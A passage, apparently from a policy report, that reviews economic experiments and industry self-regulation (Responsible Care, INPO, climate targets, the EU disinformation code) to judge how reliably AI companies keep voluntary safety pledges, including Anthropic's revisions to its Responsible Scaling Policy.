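Bad grades had little effect on contributions, but fines can have a large effect. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which players could punish one another after seeing how much each had contributed. Each punishment point reduced the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. The punisher paid one token for a single point, rising to 30 tokens for ten.

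| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 |

The difference grew over time. In the last round, groups that had stayed together gave 3.2 tokens on average without punishment and 18.2 with it. Players in these groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the other members lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

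These results conflict with any model in which people care only about money. A selfish player would never pay to punish, least of all in the last round, so nobody would have reason to fear punishment. In the repeated version of the two-firm example, firms keep the safety measure only because they value future profits. In the experiment, 82.5% of players in lasting groups gave everything in the final round, when they had no future earnings to protect.

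Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which players could see each person's contribution but could not punish. These players gave no more than players who saw only the total. This is discouraging for pledges that rely on audits and published reports without penalties, though companies, unlike these anonymous students, have a public reputation to lose.

The experiment tests the weak-punishment explanation in a setting where lapses are far easier to punish than they are for the public. Every player saw every lapse within the same round and could respond at once. People exposed to an AI company's products can seldom see its lapses that quickly or respond to them immediately.

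People may also be less willing to punish outside the laboratory. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment in which passengers saw either a small or a large breach of a social norm. The large breach made them angrier, but only about 15% reprimanded the offender in either case.

### Small fines often, or large fines rarely

Under the condition for keeping a costly pledge, a firm should be indifferent between a 50% chance of a $2 million fine and a 5% chance of a $20 million fine, if it could pay either. Kinneret Teodorescu of the Technion, an Israeli university, and colleagues tested whether people treat such penalties alike. In their experiment, described in the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), participants had many chances to earn more by reporting a false result. At first nobody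 checked. Later the experimenters checked some answers at random, fining one group often but lightly and another rarely but heavily.

Four studies with a total of 816 participants compared policies with the same expected fine. Frequent small fines reduced cheating much more than rare large ones, especially among those who had cheated most when nobody was checking. The advantage remained when participants knew the size of the fine in advance. It disappeared when the less frequent inspections were still moderately common, so the problem is punishment that is very rare.

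Teodorescu and colleagues attribute this to how people learn from experience. Someone tempted to cheat recalls a few similar occasions and what followed. If inspectors catch 5% of violations, five remembered violations will include no fine 77% of the time. If they catch half, that happens only 3% of the time. When fines are rare, most people therefore don't recall one, however large the fines are. The American Technion Society adds that when inspectors catch fewer than 10% of violations, raising the rate by a few points can cut violations drastically.

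If managers learn in the same way, the keeping condition makes rare punishment look more effective than it is.

People who read the odds of a rare event, rather than learning them from experience, tend to give the event too much weight. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites an experiment in which 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. A director who reads a report on a remote catastrophe might therefore be too cautious, while a product manager who has seen 20 releases go smoothly might not be cautious enough. Many executives have both read such reports and seen such releases, and *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* points out that the simple contrast between description and experience cannot predict what they will do.

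Heavier fines do not seem to make people expect more inspections. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) let some participants enforce a rule and others decide whether to break it. Enforcers who chose higher sanctions also chose to detect more violations, but potential offenders did not expect this. A legislature that doubled the maximum fine for AI companies might therefore have to show the companies that inspections had increased too.

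People also respond to enforcement more gradually than a formula with a sharp cut-off implies. In Cason and Gangadharan's *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006), participants moved between stricter and laxer inspection groups according to their record, and compliance changed less abruptly than the theory predicted. A somewhat larger or likelier penalty might therefore change some decisions even if it is less than the cost of the precaution, and might not change others even when it exceeds that cost.

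### Punishment that comes late

Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of delay by itself in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*. At a Harvard laboratory, 296 people tried to guess which of 32 cards the computer had drawn, earning 10 units (worth a dollar) for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one. They had four chances to cheat by looking at the card, which could also reduce a donation to charity. Each time they cheated, they had a 25% chance of a 10-unit fine and a one-round suspension. Some learned at once whether they had been caught and others two rounds later, and the punishment then followed either immediately or after another two rounds.

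| Share of opportunities in which people cheated | Punishment immediately after the verdict | Punishment two rounds after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once | 38.2% | 53.2% |
| Verdict two rounds later | 50.4% | 37.5% |

People cheated more when only the verdict or only the punishment came late, although the evidence for the late verdict was weaker. When both came late, people cheated no more than when neither did. Discounting of later punishments cannot explain this pattern alone, because it predicts that cheating rises with the total delay. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that waiting in uncertainty is unpleasant enough to deter people. That explanation is incomplete, because those who waited for a verdict and were then punished immediately were uncertain for just as long and cheated more.

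The result is evidence against simple discounting, but it gives little reason to think that a company would ignore a five-year delay. The longest delay was a few rounds in a session of about 45 minutes, and everyone received their money at the end. Delay weakens penalties for firms mainly because people can leave the job, sell their shares or go bankrupt before the punishment arrives, and nobody in the experiment could do any of these.

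Participants also cheated less than a purely selfish model would predict. Cheating earned about 6.5 units on average after allowing for punishment, against 4.2 for an honest guess, yet people declined to cheat in roughly half of the cases or more. Some may have disliked the risk, but others presumably cared about the charity or minded breaking the rules. Punishment did not reliably deter repeat cheating. Among people who had already cheated, those who had just been punished were more likely to cheat again, perhaps to recover what they had lost.

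### Blame that follows the outcome

People who punish only after an accident may let a careless firm off because it was lucky. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the odds in both cases, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the outcome.

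The original study of the heart case had a very small sample of twenty students, each of whom saw both outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was larger than in the original, and it also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count.

Outsiders often have good reason to judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. The public is in roughly this position with AI companies. But participants in these experiments had the relevant facts and still gave too much weight to the outcome. Publishing more about companies' safety work would help people judge it, but would not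 entirely stop them from excusing risky decisions that happened to turn out well.

Blame for bad outcomes still gives firms some reason to be careful. But it is as rare as the accidents, and Teodorescu's experiments suggest that rare punishment deters people least.

### From students to boards

These experiments can show that a rule changes behaviour, because the researchers decide who plays under which rule and can keep everything else nearly the same, which observers of real companies can seldom do. The experiments can also refute general claims, such as that nobody will pay to punish a stranger. In Environment for Development's account, Dannenberg acknowledges that real negotiations are more complex than the game but argues that the basic incentive problem is the same.

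The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to companies. A student who gives up a €1 chip for four strangers might not give up $100 million, and an executive who gives up that much is spending shareholders' money and may have to explain the decision to them. Boards decide as a group, with lawyers and risk specialists to correct individual mistakes. They may also select executives who are unusually willing to take risks. Companies can lobby to change the rules, which no player in these games could do.

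The games also leave out much of business competition. In the contribution experiments, a player who held back kept some money and benefited from what the others gave, but did not take their customers or put them out of business. These experiments therefore test the temptation to leave the effort to others, not the fear that a careful firm will lose the market to a careless one. The experiments on fines and delay have no rivals, so they test only the explanation based on weak punishment.

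For inspections, at least, there is evidence from real firms. *Regulation enforcement* used data on American mines from 2004 to 2009, when penalties for safety violations and the frequency of inspections rose separately. Mines did not become safer when only the penalties rose, but had significantly fewer accidents once inspections also became more frequent. Mining companies have managers, lawyers and shareholders, but they too seem to have largely ignored larger fines until they had more reason to expect them.

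## Studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Several older industries have run voluntary programmes long enough for researchers to check what members did after signing up. The most closely studied programme is Responsible Care, which American chemical companies set up after one of the deadliest industrial accidents in history.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme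 and made it a condition of membership.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without setting an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes but had never done so.

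A promise this loose is hard to break, so researchers instead asked whether members polluted less than other companies. US plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Only 130 firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

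Dirtier, larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members. A dirty firm may join because it has more to learn from other members, or because membership makes it look as careful as they are. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left during the period, so this test could have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

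The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit, because the programme caused some of the non-members' improvement.

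Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that dirtier firms joined by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they were measuring. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the company, but Dow has no new reason to change how much its Louisiana plant pollutes. If the Louisiana plant's pollution later changes compared with similar plants of non-members, the programme is probably the cause.

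A study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals nearly four years of cuts. The estimate would be misleading if Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9% in some analyses and no clear effect in others. Neither the draft nor the later version found that members' plants reduced their pollution more than comparable plants did.

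Membership might increase pollution by reducing outside pressure. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so better conduct cannot easily explain the difference. Regulators apparently treated membership as a sign of good conduct, although members were dirtier than non-members on average.

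The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the true effect could be fairly small. It would make sense for members to improve more on accidents, even without sanctions, because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas routine emissions mostly harm neighbours.

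The advantage did not last. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant difference in accidents between participants and other companies from 1995 to 2010. Either the programme had lost its effect or the other companies had caught up.

### What outside certification changed

Critics of Responsible Care had long complained that nobody checked what members reported. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Of the 58% that responded, only 17% answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

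From 2005 the association required every member to pass an audit by an independent, accredited firm and to renew its certificate every three years. Non-members faced no such requirement, so researchers had something close to a natural experiment and could compare how the two groups changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results do not exclude a small benefit, but they weaken the case that audits alone can turn a weak pledge into a strong one.

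The auditors may have checked the wrong thing, because they certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals without requiring any particular level of emissions. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, government rules also grew to cover most of Responsible Care's original activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so non-members had to do most of the same things anyway.

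The first of these explanations is incomplete. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems rather than results, yet two of the more careful studies of it found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, and those already planning to improve may be keener to get it, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including the reluctant ones.

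### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) credits INPO with much of the later transformation in nuclear safety. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the companies. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also attributes the companies' support for INPO to this shared risk.

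The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described how INPO worked around 2010. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants just for that inspection. They spent two weeks on site, watching staff at work and testing operators in simulators. INPO paid its own experts as much as the industry did, which government agencies can seldom afford.

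INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Executives also lent staff to struggling plants. Grading had little effect in the Magdeburg experiment, but the grades had no other consequences there.

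In the nuclear industry, a good deal of money depended on INPO's grades. The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged lower premiums for better-rated sites. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover. Executives therefore had a financial reason to care about a bad inspection long before any accident. But the policies covered damage to the plant, decontamination and lost power, while a federal law limited what companies would owe to the public. The premiums encouraged companies to protect the public mainly because an accident that endangered people nearby would usually wreck the reactor too.

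INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, examined their relationship in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO had no legal authority over its members, but the NRC could fine them and control their licences. The NRC inspected plants itself, and its staff at each plant had to read INPO's reports. INPO told the NRC about serious problems that a plant had not fixed.

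INPO needed this support at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where its inspectors reported widespread safety problems from December 1984, including operators asleep at work. Peer pressure failed there for more than three years, and INPO helped to force out the company's leaders only in 1988, after the plant had shut down.

The oil spill commission also describes two voluntary schemes with no such regulator behind them. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks, but the SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies persuaded the government to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The oil spill commission chose these cases as warnings, so they don't show how often such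 schemes fail.

The evidence that INPO itself improved safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every nuclear company joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own oversight after Three Mile Island. The United States has had no comparable accident since, but such accidents are too rare for this to be strong evidence. INPO's effect on everyday operations is clearer. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 estimate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that INPO's work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate, so members had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice.

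In INPO's case, King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, which made it easier for them to help each other. But regulation had also limited competition before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the presidential commission on the accident still concluded that the companies had to "dramatically change" their attitudes to safety. Weak competition was evidently not enough to make them careful. The shock of the accident was followed by inspections, insurance and a stricter regulator, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

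INPO kept its reports secret and argued that companies would be less candid if outsiders could read them. The General Accounting Office found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC did not publish a safety warning because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Secrecy may have made the plants safer, but it left people near them less able to judge their safety.

The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, and that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others say it is too early to commit, which is reasonable for firms that have yet to build anything. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman has justified such changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture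 depends partly on inspections, reducing them could weaken it.

### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Corporate climate targets are closer to AI companies' safety frameworks, because each company sets its own. They also have deadlines, so researchers can count how many companies succeeded. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies around the world that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

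| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 30.7% |

The airline Finnair was in the last group. Its financial statements that year did not mention its 2020 target, and it announced new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some companies in this group had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, but many were probably hiding a failure. Jiang and colleagues could compare some of these companies' emissions with their original targets, and found that 63% of them would have missed the target. If the same was true of the whole group, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short without saying so, more than three times the number that openly missed their targets.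 Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic is not the main reason.

The media covered only three of the 88 open failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing company Gildan, and none of the disappearances. All three companies had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Of all the companies that missed their targets and published such reports, only a third admitted it there. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading, no increase in shareholder proposals on the environment, and no general fall in media sentiment or in rating agencies' environmental scores. One agency did lower its scores for companies that had missed easy targets.

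Companies had nevertheless gained from making the promises. After they announced their targets, media coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose, though share prices did not respond. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose nothing when it missed it, provided it kept quiet. FedEx and Kraft Heinz may have suffered for admitting their failures. Their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected over the 12 trading days around the news stories, and both companies received shareholder proposals on the environment the following year. Two share prices can easily move that much by chance, but if the pattern is real, companies suffer more from admitting that they missed a target than from missing it.

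Weak punishment alone doesn't explain why 61% of the companies met their targets. Some of their managers may have cared about the climate or felt bound by the promise. Others had probably promised only what they expected to do anyway. Companies met their targets most often in health care, finance, property and information technology, where cutting emissions is relatively cheap, and least often in materials and energy. The companies also reported their own results, and some counting methods are generous. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026) explains that a company can lower its reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates, even if the power grid it uses is no cleaner.

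Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose emissions attracted more media coverage were more successful at meeting their targets. That could mean that scrutiny helps, or that companies with good news to report seek more coverage. More targets disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under pressure to meet a target may find dropping it less damaging than missing it.

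### The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

Technology companies have also reduced their promises as enforcement approached. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement among online platforms, advertisers and others to limit the spread of false information. A stronger version followed in 2022, with 43 commitments and 128 measures. Its drafters intended it to become part of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

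X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023. In January 2025 the remaining companies submitted the commitments they were willing to carry into the new regime. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* calculated that the platforms had cut their commitments by 31%, with large cuts to fact-checking, openness about political advertising and support for researchers. It named Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok as having lowered their ambitions.

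Weeks later the European Commission approved the code's integration into the Digital Services Act (*Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025). Since 1 July 2025 the code has served as a benchmark for judging whether large platforms comply with the Act. Jahangir (2025) explains in *EU Disinformation Code Takes Effect Amid Censorship Claims and Trade Tensions* that auditors now check whether platforms keep the commitments they signed. Signing remains voluntary, but platforms that do not sign must still obey the Act.

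The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is the clearest case here of a pledge weakening just before it became enforceable. It also fits the earlier prediction that a penalty for broken promises would narrow the gap in performance and widen the gap in content. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, argues that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years and were now formally abandoning them while still calling themselves signatories. If so, those companies' conduct may have changed less than their promises.

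The approach of enforcement is only one possible cause of the cuts. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* connects them to a planned switch from professional fact-checkers to user-written "community notes", and notes that the platforms had volunteered to bring a similar code on hate speech under the same law. They were apparently willing to accept some enforceable promises, but not expensive or politically awkward ones. American politicians were also attacking the EU's rules as censorship. Part of the affected public may share that view, and so may have wanted a weaker code. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, doubts that any voluntary code can fix problems that arise from how platforms make their money.

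### Which conditions AI companies meet

Andrew King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes tend to have some outside power that can discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care gained impartial checks in 2005 without any measurable improvement, which suggests that checks achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. INPO had all three features, and several other advantages that AI companies only partly share.

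| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | AI companies under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts inspect the work itself | Yes | No, only management systems from 2005 | Audits promised, methods undecided |
| A bad inspection soon costs money | Yes, through insurance | No | No |
| A regulator can stop a careless firm | Yes | Only for breaking the law | The Accord adds no such power |
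| One firm's accident threatens all | Strongly | Partly | Partly |
| Members compete little | Yes | No | No |

AI companies could meet the first condition most easily, because they employ many of the people best able to inspect a model. INPO's method of borrowing inspectors from other members would be harder to copy. An engineer from one nuclear plant could study another without threatening its business, but an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic would see secrets valuable to OpenAI. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* made the same objection to an INPO for oil companies, and added that joint action by competitors raises antitrust concerns that regulated utilities largely escape. Permanent inspectors barred from returning to a rival for some years might solve part of the problem.

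Insurance would put less pressure on AI developers than it put on the nuclear companies in INPO. A nuclear company could hardly operate without insurance, whereas the richest AI developers can bear most ordinary losses themselves. If an attacker used an AI model to help damage a hospital, the developer's own property would be unharmed, so insurance against the developer's own losses would not reflect the danger to the hospital. Insurance for harm to others would reflect it, but only if the law made developers pay for that harm.

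A government could create the missing regulator by law. The Accord does little to create one, and the disinformation code suggests that turning pledges into law is risky if companies can first remove the promises they dislike. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the minimum standard themselves. The government would also need to keep inspecting companies that pledge, since members of the chemical industry's programme received fewer planned inspections without having earned the reduction.

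The fourth condition holds in part. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably made people warier of AI companies in general, and a serious accident could lead to strict rules for all of them. But AI companies already advertise their models as safer than their rivals', whereas a nuclear company could not escape public alarm by claiming that its own reactors were better. A developer that expects to lose the race may also care little about the industry's future.

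Both INPO and Responsible Care began only after a disaster. Bhopal killed thousands of people, but a chemical plant can poison only the area around it, and Three Mile Island did far more damage to the reactor than to anyone outside. Both industries survived and had decades to improve. The AI industry may not have that opportunity if its first major failure is also its largest. The smaller incidents of 2026, which came before the Accord, could serve as the warning instead, but they have so far produced nothing as demanding as INPO. INPO's inspectors also had one advantage, because they knew from Three Mile Island how a reactor could fail and could look for the same weaknesses at dozens of similar plants. An AI inspector may have to recognise a kind of failure that has never happened before.

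## How AI companies have kept, changed and dropped their pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments on safety to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. AI companies have since published, rewritten and sometimes withdrawn many other pledges. Competition or weak penalties could explain why a company broke or weakened a promise, but the company may also have learned that a safeguard was unnecessary, or found that it had promised something it could not measure or carry out.

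### Scores for the 2023 commitments

The companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief could copy them and run the model. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

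Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53% in the conference version of the paper, and other versions differ by about a point. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

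A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a point only where they found evidence in the company's own documents, and companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reports. They have strong commercial reasons to guard their model weights and sensible security reasons not to describe how. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models. The 17% therefore reflects a lack of disclosure at least as much as neglect. The method can also be too generous, since a company may describe a practice well but carry it out badly, or describe something it would have done without signing.

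The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, include the industry's fiercest rivals, and each scored at least 60%. This does not fit the simplest version of the competition explanation. These companies are also rich and closely watched, which may matter more than rivalry. Weak punishment explains the low average better. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so a company lost little by publishing nothing.

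Loose drafting also contributed. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so, read literally, they did not cover any model from a company that never surpassed that year's best. When more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, failed.

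The Future of Life Institute's index is more useful for the facts it collects than for its grades. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, which gave the graders some information that a search of public documents would miss. But the grades mostly compare companies with the graders' idea of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it made and still fail. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute organised. The graders chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed.

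Most importantly, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. These are also the top four companies in the index. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, so they had none to weaken. Meta even rose from sixth place to fourth, helped by a more detailed framework.

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they would support a slowdown or pause in AI development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. Companies facing a collective-action problem would take this position, but so would companies that wanted credit for restraint and expected these conditions never to be met.

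### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other AI company had a safety framework, and keeps the old versions online. The policy required stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was the next step up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the company's commitment to pause development and release if the next set of safeguards was not ready in time.

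The pause commitment had an escape clause from the beginning. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened the clause to cover another developer being about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in ordinary competition. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Competition is the best explanation for the broader clause, because only a rival's behaviour could trigger it.

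The October 2024 version also followed some small breaches. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The new version allowed six months between rounds. Anthropic plausibly explained that quarterly testing left too little time to improve the tests, though doubling a deadline after missing it looks like lowering a promise to avoid breaking it. Poor drafting explains this case better than competition does. Outsiders know about these breaches only because the company reported them, so there may have been others.

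In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined ASL-4 by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said that it had defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4, though it had not published the early-warning tests it had originally promised.

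In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each next level's tests in advance, but it did not disclose this prominently. It recorded the change in the policy's changelog, explaining that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct steps. Its website summary of the same version mentions only the replacement commitment. The explanation is a fair criticism of how the original commitment was drafted, but a company that expected consequences for dropping a promise would probably have explained itself more fully or kept the promise, which required only staff time.

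The other change, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working under a foreign state's influence from the threats it covered, and it now excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. If so, the company had learned where the danger lay, but it did so just before the standard took effect, and outsiders could not check whether it could have met the earlier wording.

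### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The company kept the safeguards already in force but gave up most of the stricter ones it had promised for more capable models.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | If safeguards are not ready, unless a rival is going ahead without them | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and Anthropic does not |
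| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model can do the job of an entry-level researcher | A model can fit two years of past AI progress into one |
| Written case that risks are acceptable at that threshold | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
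| Overall assessment of risk | Not required | A public Risk Report every three to six months, including some unreleased models |

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as binding. It kept a senior officer in charge of the policy and a channel for staff to report violations. It would also have to try to match any rival's safeguard that was clearly better and cost about the same or less.

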